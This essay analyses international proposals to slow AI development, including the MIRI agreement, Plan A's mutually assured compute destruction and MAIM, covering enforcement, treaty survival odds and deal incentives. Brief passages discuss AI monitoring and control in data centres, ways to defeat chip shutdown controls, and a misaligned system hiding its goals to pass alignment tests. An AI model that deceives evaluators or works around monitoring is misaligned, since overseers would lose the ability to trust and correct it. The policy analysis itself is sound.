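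The NPT has never been amended, and its members adapt it through consensus at conferences held every five years. Scher and colleagues see their own consensus rule as a strength because it protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. That argument is convincing for a ban on nuclear weapons, whose basic terms can stay the same for decades. But AI limits may need frequent tightening as algorithms improve, and a government could weaken the agreement by blocking a tighter limit, just as it could by voting for a looser one.

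An AI regime would also have less time to set up than the nuclear one did. The IAEA was already thirteen years old when the NPT came into force in 1970, so the treaty could rely on existing staff. No such organisation exists for AI, and under the MIRI agreement a new one would have to receive the world's chip registers within 120 days. Governments could shorten the delay by recruiting and training inspectors before they agreed on any limits.

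### One international project

A single joint project would avoid disputes over what each country's companies may train. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a ban on everyone else. Every government would then refuse the American company in the worked example. The project's members would still need a voting rule for deciding when to train a stronger model.

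Older joint ventures offer two voting rules. At CERN, the European physics laboratory, each member state has one vote however much it pays. Intelsat, a satellite consortium founded in 1964, weighted votes by investment, and the United States began with about 61 per cent. In an AI project, Intelsat's rule would probably give control to the United States, which has most of the computing power, and China would have little reason to join. CERN's rule would give both powers the same vote as the smallest member. Neither organisation began as a partnership between rivals, and the Soviet Union responded to Intelsat by setting up its own satellite organisation, Intersputnik.

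Scher and colleagues list a joint project among the alternatives to their plan, but object that nobody, including an international body, knows how to align advanced AI. Pooling the work would end the race between the members, but they still wouldn't know how to align what they built. Scher and colleagues do include a cautious, globally monitored joint project among the possible conditions for later lifting the restrictions.

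Kokotajlo objects that monopolies and oligopolies on AI are inherently dangerous. Plan A tries to get the main advantage of a joint project, shared knowledge, by making companies publish, while many companies in many countries still build the models. A commenter in the same discussion suggested that the critic who faulted Plan A for lacking a procedure would probably prefer a monopoly accountable to the United Nations. Such a monopoly would have a clear chain of command, but it would need a mandate from the same governments that could not agree on a voting rule for Plan A.

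Another kind of joint project would leave out both superpowers. Middle-sized countries would pool their money, researchers and data to build their own frontier models, so that they would not have to depend on American or Chinese companies. Unless those countries also accepted the limits, their project would add another competitor to the AI race.

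## What would happen if a state broke the deal?

If a state broke the deal, any response would be up to other states, because neither plan creates an army or a police force. The MIRI agreement lists what they may do, from asking questions to bombing data centres. Plan A prepares the punishment by putting each superpower's new data centres where the other can destroy them. Under both plans, a government would still have to act after finding a violation, and Plan A's critics doubt that it would.

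### From complaints to force in the MIRI agreement

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the response to a violation can go through five stages:

1. One party complains about another, which has five days to explain itself.
2. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the Executive Council can ask its technical staff to gather documents, hold closed technical sessions or order an inspection. The accused state must let inspectors in within 24 hours.
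3. If the Council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force.
4. Individual states can restrict trade, assets and visas, or appeal to the UN Security Council.
5. As a last resort, a state can take what the draft calls Protective Actions, such as cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chip clusters and military strikes on AI hardware.

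Under the draft, a state may impose sanctions or use force if there is credible evidence that somebody is working towards superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. It does not need a ruling from the Council, where the United States or China could veto one. Sanctions must come before force except in an emergency.

The draft also limits the use of force. An attack must be proportionate, spare civilians where practical, and not serve as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government. The attacker must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. All parties promise in advance not to treat a measured attack as aggression or retaliate against it. The Council reviews every attack afterwards, but an attacker with a seat on the Council could presumably veto any penalty.

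Arms control agreements usually leave such threats unspoken. Scher and colleagues spell them out because they think deterrence is essential to the agreement, and because written rules may prevent abuse. Their precedents include Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that wrecked many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, so these cases are good evidence that powerful states will use force against weaker ones, but little evidence of whether China would bomb a data centre in Texas or whether Washington would honour its promise not to retaliate.

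The procedure may also be too slow. The team chose five days because the Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten and AI moves faster, but it acknowledges that even five may be too long. By the earlier training-run arithmetic, a state with 100,000 H100s could pass the legal limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours. In five days it could use about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or fourteen times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Nobody knows whether that would be enough to produce something dangerous, but a government that thought so would have to treat the case as an emergency and act before it received an answer.

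### States that never join

The agreement's controls on the spread of chips are aimed mainly at states outside it. Members would refuse to sell them AI chips, and the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would also require a licence for sales of other advanced chips. Both texts encourage members to spy on AI projects in non-member states and allow Protective Actions against them. A state that joined and later left would remain a legitimate target.

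The book's version also makes it easier to justify an attack. Its definition of superintelligence includes a presumption that anyone who trains a model above the limits without permission is trying to build one, so an attacker would not have to prove intent. A note to the treaty compares a single superintelligence built by a non-member to a mass thermonuclear exchange. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without signing the NPT, which shows why the drafters worry about holdouts.

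The legal basis for using force is weak. Both drafts cite the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about whether it allows a strike on an enemy that is about to attack, and a training run is much further from an armed attack than that. Members could waive their objections by signing, but this would not bind states that never signed. Scher and colleagues expect few states to refuse to join, because the United States and China could offer members security and access to AI infrastructure and impose sanctions on those that did refuse.

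### How mutually assured compute destruction would work

Plan A needs a faster and more certain response because it lets the world build far more chips, which would speed up any race after a breakdown. One of the scenario's co-authors accepts that this could easily leave the world in more danger than if there had been no slowdown. The AI Futures Project therefore has the world deliberately adopt mutually assured compute destruction (MACD).

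Forethought describes an arrangement in which the United States would build nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada, next to the United States. American chips would work only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips would need the same from the United States. If China detected that the Americans had broken the deal, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the American data centres.

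The co-author explains the choice of countries by what would happen if the deal collapsed. The United States could not defend a site in Mongolia against China, but it could destroy its own equipment before leaving so that China could not take it. China could do the same in Canada, so no bombing would be needed. If the sites were further from the rival, the two powers might fight over them, one might keep its own, or both might decide that an attack was not worth it. According to 80,000 Hours, the aim is to destroy the compute without bloodshed or a third world war.

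Both sides would keep a smaller reserve, which the authors call cold storage, out of the other's reach. The reserve is divided in roughly the proportions that existed before the deal, so that a breakdown returns everyone to the old balance. Forethought gives the shares of world compute as follows:

| | Share in 2040, while the deal holds | Share of the reserve, after destruction |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 80% |
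| China | 20% | 8% |
| All others | 45% | 12% |

The American lead over China would grow from less than 2:1 to 10:1, and the total would be far smaller. If the reserve were the size of the world's 2030 stock, an intelligence explosion would again run at about its 2030 speed. The co-author suggests adding to the reserve things that both sides would want to survive, such as the weights of especially safe models, or chips that can run only those models.

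Friedman objects that the plan treats Mongolia and Canada as convenient locations and ignores their interests as states. The scale of the build-out strengthens his objection. Even if chips by 2032 needed a tenth of an H100's power for the same work, the five billion H100-equivalents that the American cap allows would use 350 gigawatts, about three-quarters of average electricity consumption in the United States today. Mongolia has about 3.5 million people, and its government could demand a lot in return for agreeing to this, or change its mind after an election. Canada would have to accept Chinese facilities that its closest ally had promised to destroy if necessary.

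### Could the other side act in time?

The first of three challenges Forethought sees for MACD is detecting a violation quickly. It describes a careful cheating state that would undermine the monitoring equipment, secretly start an intelligence explosion and keep copying the improved weights and algorithms somewhere safe. Meanwhile, the state would prepare to defend its own data centres and to attack its rival's as soon as the rival noticed.

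Forethought's estimates imply that if a state started an intelligence explosion in 2033 and inspectors took three days to notice, a fifth of it would already be over. By 2040 the whole explosion would take less than a day, so inspectors who took three days would notice only after it had finished. Destroying the data centres would still stop the state from using them, but the state would already have the results.

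A commenter under Forethought's post points out that extra chips cannot shorten a research step that has to wait a week for its result. A cheater with several such steps left would need weeks to finish them, which would give inspectors time to respond. It is unclear how many steps are like this, and a company that had spent a decade running billions of AI researchers would have had time to find ways around many of them.

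The cheater could also have millions of those expert-level AI researchers search for weaknesses in the monitoring system. Forethought suggests that developers everywhere should train their models to refuse such work. It admits this would be awkward, since the engineers who strengthen the monitoring have to search for the same weaknesses.

The second challenge is to destroy the data centres before the cheater can protect them. The cheater might have disabled the shutdown mechanism in its chips beforehand, disrupted the rival's armed forces, or flown in troops to hold the sites. To make this harder, Forethought would ban each power from keeping any military presence in or near the country that hosts its data centres. A host like Mongolia would help, because it borders only Russia and China, and American troops could not reach it without crossing one of them.

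The "continue" messages look more promising, because a chip that needs regular permission stops when the rival does nothing. But they depend on shutdown controls that hostile engineers cannot remove, and controls inside chips are still early in development.

### Would a government choose to destroy the data centres?

Forethought worries most about the third challenge. If the United States cheats and China finds out in time, China can either destroy the American data centres, in which case the United States destroys China's, or leave them alone and race.

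| China's choice | Data centres | Chinese compute compared with American | Immediate cost to China | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy | Both powers lose them | One-tenth | Most of its AI-run industry | A slower race, with the United States ahead on any weights and algorithms it has copied out |
| Race | Both powers keep them | Just over half | None | A very fast race, with the United States ahead |

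If China cares only about its economy and its chance of winning, racing is better on both counts. Destroying the data centres makes sense only if Chinese leaders believe that a very fast race is likely to end in an AI takeover. The condition can be written as:

(r − d) × T > E + W

Here r is the chance of a takeover if China races, d is the chance if it destroys the data centres, T is the harm a takeover would do, E is the economic loss, and W is the harm from falling further behind the United States. A leader who put r at 40 per cent and d at 20 per cent would destroy the data centres if a takeover seemed more than five times as bad as E and W combined. A leader who put them at 4 and 2 per cent would do so only if it seemed more than fifty times as bad. A leader who believes that a takeover means human extinction might accept either ratio, but a successor who thought the danger exaggerated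 would not. Forethought points out that presidents change and that public support for a slowdown may fade.

The table somewhat understates the value of destruction because it leaves out the benefit of a longer race. If the race lasted a year instead of a day, the two governments would have a chance to negotiate again, and China might be able to recover some of what it had lost.

The economic loss would extend beyond the data centres. If the chip factories survived, the cheater could quickly rebuild, and if the robots survived, they could build new factories. Plan A therefore lets the rival destroy the special economic zones too, so carrying out the threat would wipe out most of the physical economy. Forethought notes that Nvidia's lobbying got export controls on its chips removed, and expects far greater pressure against destruction on this scale.

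Ordinary voters would object too. According to Astral Codex Ten, the citizens' dividend in the story depends on the production of compute and rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. A leader who ordered the destruction of the data centres would end the income that most of the population had come to rely on. The co-author thinks the downside of exposing the data centres is very small, since both sides would only return to an agreed starting point. That may be right in the first year of the deal, but by 2035 going back to that point would be an economic disaster.

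If China cheated instead, destruction would raise the American lead from less than 2:1 to 10:1, giving the United States a strategic reason to carry out its threat despite the same economic loss. Washington might even be tempted to treat ambiguous evidence as proof. The reserve is meant to reassure the United States that it will keep its lead if the deal fails, but it also makes the Chinese threat less believable than the American one. Dividing the reserve more evenly would reduce this problem but make the deal harder for Washington to accept.

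### Why nuclear deterrence is a poor model

The name MACD deliberately recalls mutually assured destruction, under which neither the United States nor Russia launches its nuclear weapons because the other would respond in kind. There, the forbidden act and the punishment are both a nuclear attack, whereas in MACD the forbidden act is cheating and the punishment is an attack on the cheater's data centres. As Forethought argues, fear of retaliation then protects the cheater, since China would hesitate to destroy American data centres if it might lose its own.

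A country that punished a cheater would also have to sacrifice much of its still-intact economy, whereas a country that has just suffered a nuclear attack has already lost its cities and has little more to lose by retaliating.

A closer Cold War parallel is the American promise to defend Western Europe with nuclear weapons. French leaders doubted that a US president would risk New York to save Paris, and France built its own weapons partly for that reason. The promise was never tested in a war, so we can't tell from it whether a government would make such a sacrifice. But the Soviet Union had to consider that the US might keep its promise, and a cheater might be similarly cautious even if punishment were far from certain.

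### Three or more powers

By 2040 countries other than the United States and China would own 45 per cent of the world's compute, more than either superpower. Forethought asks what would happen if Europe, for example, became able to start an intelligence explosion. The United States might be able to reach only some of Europe's data centres and China only the others, so neither could destroy them all. The United States would then have to trust China to destroy its share, and could not stop China and Europe if they cheated together.

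Permission messages could solve part of this. European chips could be designed to need messages from both Washington and Beijing, so that either could stop all of them. But either could then also switch off Europe's AI during a trade dispute. Europe would want the same control over American and Chinese chips, and each country added to the arrangement would be another government able to stop the whole system by accident or out of spite.

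### Taking the decision away from people

Forethought suggests automating the response so that a cheater could no longer hope the other side's leaders would hesitate. As the stock of compute grew, governments would program highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres when they detected a violation, without human approval.

A false alarm would cause enormous destruction. If the system had a 1 per cent chance each year of mistaking an innocent event for a violation, the chance of at least one mistake in ten years would be nearly 10 per cent. A third country or a terrorist group could also set off the destruction on purpose if it could fake the evidence. Governments would have to trust an AI system with this power before researchers had solved alignment, which is the problem the slowdown is supposed to give them time to solve.

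A milder version would use the permission messages. Officials would have to renew them every few days, and the chips would stop if they didn't, so the deal would be enforced even if officials hesitated. But no government would want a rival's economy to stop because an official was ill, so both would probably automate the renewals. Enforcement would then depend again on somebody deciding to cancel them.

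The blogger Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* treats MACD as the scenario's own answer to worries about accumulated compute. Forethought knew of that answer when it wrote, and had raised the problem with the AI Futures Project when the scenario was a draft. The co-author's case for Mongolia and Canada partly addresses the objection, since governments are more likely to carry out a threat that kills nobody and needs no war. But it does not explain why a leader would give up most of the economy over a danger that many advisers might doubt.

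### Sabotage without a treaty

A 2025 proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) does not rely on an agreement. If one state aggressively tried to dominate AI on its own, its rivals would sabotage the project by secretly degrading its training runs or, at the extreme, bombing its data centres. According to the proposal, sabotage is easy enough that the great powers already face this threat. Zvi describes MACD as a version of MAIM.

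MAIM better explains why a state would choose to act. A state that is behind improves its own position by sabotaging the leader, so it has a motive even if it does not believe that AI might take over the world. It does not have to destroy its own data centres, and a covert operation might not provoke retaliation.

MAIM is worse at almost everything else Plan A is meant to do. Without inspectors, each state would have to rely on its spies to judge what a rival was building, and without agreed limits, nobody could be sure which projects would provoke an attack. The targets would be on the home soil of nuclear-armed states, so a strike could start the war that the sites in Mongolia and Canada are meant to avoid. The leading state would respond by hiding and protecting its projects. MAIM deters a state from getting far ahead, but two states advancing at the same speed would have little reason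 to sabotage each other and could go through an intelligence explosion side by side.

The MIRI agreement's Protective Actions resemble MAIM with rules added. The parties would agree beforehand on what justifies an attack, try sanctions first where there was time, and promise not to retaliate. Plan A would also depend on something like MAIM at the start. New data centres take a year or more to build, so for at least the first year nearly all American and Chinese chips would still be in their own countries, and neither government could destroy the other's chips without attacking its territory.

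## How long would the slowdown last, and how would it end?

The threat of punishment has to stay credible for as long as the slowdown lasts, which is about eleven years under Plan A and possibly several decades under the MIRI agreement.

In the AI 2040 scenario, the United States and China make their deal in 2029, let training resume in the early 2030s and stop raising the capability ceiling in the mid-2030s. Around 2040, once researchers are very certain their AI systems are aligned, both governments give those systems final say over what Astral Codex Ten calls the sovereignty layer of government. Presidents and party leaders would still make day-to-day policy, but an aligned AI would control the nuclear missiles and would refuse to launch them for anyone attempting a coup. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

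These dates are flexible. Alexander says that superintelligence arrives so soon after the handover only to keep the story moving, and that if the trusted AI systems asked for time until 2100, people should give it to them. He also describes about ten years of alignment research during the pause, although the story's timeline has room for only about five. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

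The MIRI agreement has unlimited duration, and Scher and colleagues expect that the halt might have to last for decades. Plan S is also open-ended, and the scenario's short account of it ends without a definite outcome. A Lightcone staff member who worked on the scenario would like a version of Plan S that gains more than 25 years.

### Why Plan A's authors would not wait for decades

Alexander worries mainly that in a long slowdown the deal would collapse before anyone had made use of it, and the race would start again from the same place. A long slowdown would also give a covert project more time, so he wants the declared developers to finish their work in the decade or so before such a project could become decisive.

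Better chips and algorithms set a looser deadline for the slowdown. After ten years of algorithmic progress at the historical rate, a single H100 could do in about five hours work that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today, the MIRI agreement's limit. Once a university-sized cluster could train a dangerous model, no government could be sure that a rival had not hidden a few such clusters. Alexander thinks cheap measures could slow this trend, but that stopping it might take authoritarian methods or slower economic growth.

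The risks of nuclear war, engineered pandemics and mirror life (synthetic organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise) also accumulate over time. Alexander worries much less about these than about the danger from AI in the next five years. But alignment research would gradually reduce the danger from AI while the other risks kept adding up, and eventually another year of delay would do more harm than good. He thinks that point is decades away rather than centuries.

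### The odds that a deal survives

One of the scenario's co-authors, citing a supplement by another member of the team, estimates a chance of about 50 per cent that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades in its first ten years. Friedman puts it at roughly 48 per cent.

To see what this implies for longer deals, assume that the chance of failure is the same every year and call it p. The deal then has a 50 per cent chance of surviving ten years if:

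(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.5, so p = 1 − 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 0.067, or about 7 per cent a year

The chance that it has failed after 25 years is 1 − 0.5^(25/10), or about 82 per cent.

| Years after the deal | Chance that it has broken down or seriously degraded |
|---|---|
| 5 | 29% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 11 (Plan A's handover) | 53% |
| 25 | 82% |
| 30 | 88% |

The constant rate is an assumption, and the AI Futures estimate covers only the first ten years. If the yearly risk changed after that, the 25-year figure would be 63 per cent at a yearly risk of 2 per cent and 96 per cent at 15 per cent. The risk could plausibly fall if verification improves. *plan a by ai 2040*, a commentary on the scenario, quotes a passage in which lie detectors make agreements "more stable than ever", because anyone who wants to cheat needs an excuse for refusing the test. The risk could also plausibly rise if a growing stock of chips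 makes cheating more rewarding.

Plan A has a slightly less than even chance of reaching 2040 intact, so a short timetable reduces the risk of failure without removing it. A long halt also gains some time even if it fails early. At the constant failure rate, a halt planned for 25 years would last about 12 on average, compared with about 8 for a deal planned for 11 years, although the longer halt is much less likely to reach its planned end. The estimate counts serious decline as failure, as well as collapse, so some of the failed deals would still be slowing AI down.

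### START and the Iran deal

Astral Codex Ten gives two examples of deals that decayed. The START treaties on nuclear weapons held for a few decades before Russia suspended its part in 2023, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* also argues that deals decay, and says the START treaties fell apart after thirty years.

Both START treaties expired on schedule, so it is a little unfair to say that START "fell apart." The first took nine years of intermittent talks to negotiate and expired in 2009. New START took over fourteen months later. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed launchers each, according to a Quincy Institute brief by Devyatkin (2026). It expired on 5 February 2026, the latest date its text allowed. The Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026) describes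 it as the last treaty limiting the two arsenals. The two governments failed to agree on a replacement, which is a danger for any treaty with a fixed term.

An unlimited term avoids that danger, but countries can still withdraw or stop complying. The 1987 INF treaty had no end date, yet the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations, and in 2025 Russia announced that it would no longer abide by the treaty either.

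The Iran deal is the more worrying precedent. President Trump withdrew from it on 8 May 2018, less than three years after it was signed and a little over two years after it took effect (Ploughshares, *8 Years Since the JCPOA*, 2026). International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. The deal failed because a new American president disliked it, so better monitoring would not have saved it.

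After leaving the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the United States took eight years to reach another. An expert interviewed in the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *The United States and Iran Reach a Deal but Agree to Little* judged that the June 2026 agreement, as reported, seemed to give Iran more than the 2015 deal and get less in return. If an AI deal collapsed when an intelligence explosion was close, there would not be eight years to negotiate another.

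An AI deal signed in 2029 would face American presidential elections in 2032 and 2036 before the handover, and a 25-year deal would face six. Any of them could bring in a president who had campaigned against the deal.

Other treaties have done better. The NPT has been in force since 1970, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. If a treaty had a constant 7 per cent chance of ending each year, it would have only a 2 per cent chance of lasting as long as the NPT has, and an 11 per cent chance of lasting the INF treaty's 32 years. These two treaties make the AI Futures estimate look pessimistic, but they are famous cases rather than a fair sample. The NPT also survived North Korea's departure because one more small nuclear state did not end the regime, whereas a single state that left an AI deal and built superintelligence could end it for everyone.

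### The case for a long halt

Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They therefore designed an agreement that can last for decades, but that leaders could end early if alignment turned out to be easier than feared. They also expect leaders to want years to deal with concentrated power, misuse and mass unemployment, even if researchers solved alignment quickly.

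The MIRI team doubts the main assumption behind Plan A's shorter timetable, that AI systems can do most of the alignment research. Early human-level systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and more capable systems would have a better chance but be more dangerous to build. The systems would also have to be either already aligned or safe to use while misaligned, and the team considers each unlikely.

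Plan A relies on the second possibility, at least at first. Alexander describes data centres in which AI systems from other companies and countries watch every action, and security teams practise against models built to misbehave. Researchers would use whatever honest work they could get from the AIs to make the next systems more trustworthy, and eventually put tens of billions of researcher-years into alignment. He accepts that these controls would fail against a superintelligence.

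The extra time could also be used to enhance human intelligence, for example through genetic selection or brain implants. A participant in the AI Futures Project discussion considered this the main reason to prefer Plan S, since smarter and wiser people might find options that nobody can see today. The participant imagined raising the whole population's IQ by 45 points, or three standard deviations. One of the scenario's authors replied that this was almost impossible within 30 years and very unlikely within 60, because most people would have to accept the technology first. The author also worried that a small enhanced group might build superintelligence faster.

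Enhancing a small group would be quicker, but probably still too slow for most deals. Children born with enhanced genes in 2030 would be 25 in 2055. Under the constant-rate assumption, a deal signed in 2029 would have a 16 per cent chance of lasting that long. Implants for adults could work sooner, if they could be developed.

A shutdown that also destroyed chips and chip factories would depend less on the treaty's survival. A commenter who proposed this thought that rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years. If it took 10, the world could be back in a full race 25 years after the deal only if the deal had failed by year 15. The chance of that is 65 per cent, compared with an 82 per cent chance that the deal fails by year 25. If rebuilding took 20 years, the deal would have to fail within five years, which has a 29 per cent chance. The rebuilding estimate is on the long side, since governments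 could start with smaller factories, and better algorithms would reduce the number of chips they needed. The MIRI agreement would get little of this protection because it leaves chips and factories in place.

A defender of the MIRI approach added that a long halt does not rule out a gradual approach later. Governments that could choose the pace of AI development could still follow something like Plan A after 30 years, although the defender accepted that circumstances might have changed by then.

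### Years gained and work done

The scenario co-author who would prefer five well-used years to ten with weak models thinks alignment might need hundreds or thousands of years of progress at human speed. In that case, 25 years of human research would be far too little. AI researchers who thought a hundred times faster than people could in principle do 500 years of work during Plan A's five-year pause, if experiments did not slow them down. That would be enough for the lower part of the co-author's range but not the upper part.

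The co-author also argues that a slowdown can do harm if it comes too early or governments run it badly. It could use up the political will for a better one, give rivals time to catch up, and leave more chips for a later race. A badly run slowdown might, for example, cap computing power uniformly, with no exception for safety research, because regulators could not tell that research apart from work on stronger models. The co-author thinks even a crude slowdown would probably be better than none, but that the difference between a well-run slowdown and a crude one is bigger than the difference between a crude one and a race.

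Scher and colleagues would accept the drawbacks of stopping early, because a government that waited for the ideal moment could miss it. Stopping early wastes some research on models that soon become obsolete, a significant but recoverable loss.

### Deciding that it is safe to go on

Each plan needs a test for ending the slowdown, and somebody to apply it.

| | Planned length | What must happen first | Who judges |
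|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | About 11 years to the handover, longer if necessary | Near-certainty that AI systems are aligned, then an alignment method that provably works for superintelligence | Governments before the handover, trusted AI systems afterwards |
| MIRI agreement | No end date, possibly decades | A track record in alignment research, expert consensus, and controls on misuse and proliferation | The United States and China, by consensus |
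| Plan S | No end date, more than 25 years in one version | Not specified | Not specified |

In the best case Alexander describes for Plan A, researchers replace today's models with a more mathematical kind of AI and prove that it is aligned, or at least that it accepts correction. Without a proof, governments would have to rely on experiments, many of them run by the AI systems whose trustworthiness is in question. A misaligned system that hid its goals well enough to pass the first test would then help judge the second. Comparing systems from rival companies would help, unless they had all learned the same bad habits. The scenario also includes reliable lie detectors for AI by 2037, but nobody has built one yet.

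Scher and colleagues leave the details of their test open. They suggest that the alignment field should have a years-long record of solving problems, that experts should agree that the methods work for superintelligence, and that a cautious, globally monitored project should build it. Leaders might also require progress on unemployment or concentration of power. The draft agreement contains no separate clause for ending the halt, so the Executive Council would presumably have to amend the agreement, and either power could refuse.

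The agreement bans the stronger models on which researchers would most want to test their methods, so a good track record on weaker ones might not persuade anyone. Plan A would allow more realistic tests, but only by building systems that could be dangerous if the controls failed. The MIRI team also acknowledges that leaders might abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves if they feared that a covert project was close to it.

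### What waiting would cost

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would mean giving up beneficial AI capabilities, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and ending the American lead. The models that stayed in use would still be valuable, though. Kokotajlo thinks that even AI frozen at today's abilities would change the world over the next 20 years as much as the internet did.

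Plan A is supposed to require a much smaller sacrifice. In the scenario, GDP grows by about 85 per cent a year by 2032–33, so a single year brings as much growth as 21 years at 3 per cent. By 2036–37, only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs. Alexander tells people who oppose any slowdown that if they hope for a cancer cure by 2050, Plan A would deliver one by 2035.

These forecasts assume that AI can do most jobs and that power plants, factories and permits keep up. *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* says the scenario should cover in more detail what happens if AI advances more slowly than its authors expect. With slower progress, Plan A would produce less growth and a halt would give up less.

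If Alexander is right about cancer, a halt that delayed the cure from 2035 to 2050 would lead to up to 150 million more deaths, since cancer kills about ten million people a year. That is nearly 2 per cent of the world's population, so, counting only people alive today, the halt would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of human extinction by more than about two percentage points. If AI could prevent all deaths, including those from ageing, the same delay would lead to about 900 million more deaths, and the halt would have to cut the risk by about 11 points. On those terms, people who put the danger at 10 per cent could reasonably reject a long halt, and people who put it at 50 per cent could accept it.

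The danger of breakdown also bears on how long to wait. Another year is worthwhile only if:

g > p × L + c

Here g is how much a year of alignment work reduces the risk of catastrophe, p is the yearly chance that the deal fails, L is how much worse a breakdown would be than an orderly end now, and c is the yearly harm from everything else, including other dangers and lost benefits. If p is 7 per cent and L is 20 percentage points, a year of alignment work would have to reduce the risk by more than 1.4 percentage points to justify continuing the slowdown for that year, even before counting c.

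Much of the disagreement comes from different estimates of L. Someone who believes that building superintelligence now would almost certainly kill everyone sees little difference between a breakdown and an orderly end, so L is close to zero and waiting does little harm. Someone who thinks researchers have nearly solved alignment believes a breakdown would lose a lot, and should want to finish soon. Governments might start a slowdown with the first view and move towards the second as the research succeeded, but they could also move that way because they were tired of waiting.

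## What must be true before such a deal is possible?

Two rival governments would have to sign the deal, and neither is close to doing so. Both plans need five conditions to hold at roughly the same time.

| Condition | What the plans assume | How far it holds in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders in both capitals believe the danger is real | Leaders act once they understand the risk; in Plan A, China also wants a deal because it is behind | Not yet, though concern has grown |
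| Each government can control its own companies | Both can make companies declare chips, admit foreign inspectors and stop training | Partly; Washington has halted a single product, and Beijing may not know where all its chips are |
| A few firms make nearly all AI chips | Governments can count new chips at the factory | Largely, but several of the firms are in third countries |
| Inspection tools are ready | One to two years of work would be enough | No; the main devices are prototypes or designs |
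| Nobody has a model or algorithm that makes the limits useless | Dangerous AI still needs large, visible amounts of compute | Probably, but less securely each year |

### What leaders would have to believe

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to halt AI development. They expect political will to follow once leaders understand the risk. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo says China's leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously now, but might after more incidents like the Hugging Face attack.

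Friedman calls this an "awakening" theory of politics, which attributes disagreement to a lack of information. Chinese leaders might fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under the Party's control to stronger AI under an international regime that exposes their research and limits their armed forces.

Fear of AI also does not lead directly to a deal with China. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that the scenario has political leaders adopt the AI safety community's whole framework by 2028, including the idea that AI policy is inseparable from competition with Beijing. Most politicians see the two as unrelated. A president who worried mainly about jobs could regulate American companies without negotiating with China.

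### The incentive argument

Competition, as well as fear of losing control of AI, can give both countries a reason to make a deal. In Astral Codex Ten's account, the American government wants to slow AI down, but analysts keep warning that China would carry on and gain a dangerous advantage. A verified deal lets the United States regulate without being overtaken. China shares some of the American worries and is also losing the race, so an enforced tie is better for it than a likely loss.

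Fear of coming second in AI has already shaped US policy. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips partly because of a belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence would gain irreversible dominance.

A simple game makes the argument more precise. Suppose each government values the possible outcomes as follows:

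- a catastrophe that ruins both countries: 0
- the rival wins the race: 20
- a verified deal: 60
- its own side wins the race: 100

Suppose also that a race has a 30 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, whether one country races or both do. If both race and avoid catastrophe, the United States wins three times out of four. A country that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe. The numbers are illustrative, and the table gives the value to the United States first.

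| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 60, 60 | 14, 70 |
| **US races** | 70, 14 | 56, 28 |

Without verification, each country does better by racing whatever the other does. If China holds back, the United States gets 70 by racing and 60 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 56 by racing and 14 by holding back. Both therefore race, and the United States gets 56 and China 28, although each would get 60 if both held back.

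Inspections and penalties are meant to rule out the two outcomes in which one country races alone. The governments then choose between a joint deal and a joint race, and both choose the deal. China gains 32 points from the deal and the United States only 4, which fits Kokotajlo's view that the United States is less likely to want one.

### When the leader expects to win safely

The American preference for the deal is fragile because it depends on two beliefs. If q is the chance of catastrophe and w is a country's chance of winning when there is no catastrophe, the value of a joint race to that country is:

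(1 − q) × (100w + 20(1 − w))

If w is 75 per cent, the United States prefers a deal worth 60 only if q is above 25 per cent. If the president were certain of winning, q would have to be above 40 per cent.

| What the two governments believe | Value of racing to the US | Value of racing to China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% risk; US wins three times in four | 56 | 28 | Both prefer the deal |
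| 10% risk; US wins three times in four | 72 | 36 | US races |
| 10% risk; even chances | 54 | 54 | Both prefer the deal |
| 10% risk; each expects to win three times in four | 72 | 72 | Both race |

In the first two rows, China wants the deal just to avoid losing, whether or not it fears misaligned AI. The United States has to think either that the danger is fairly high or that its lead is insecure. The last row is the worst case, because both governments are confident and at least one must be wrong.

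Concessions could make a deal possible in the second row. If the governments split the same total benefit unevenly, with 75 for the United States and 45 for China, both would do better than by racing. Plan A includes concessions to each side. The United States gives up its lead in algorithms, because everyone publishes, but the deal locks in some of its advantage in compute. Kokotajlo has no strong view on the exact terms and would leave them to the negotiators.

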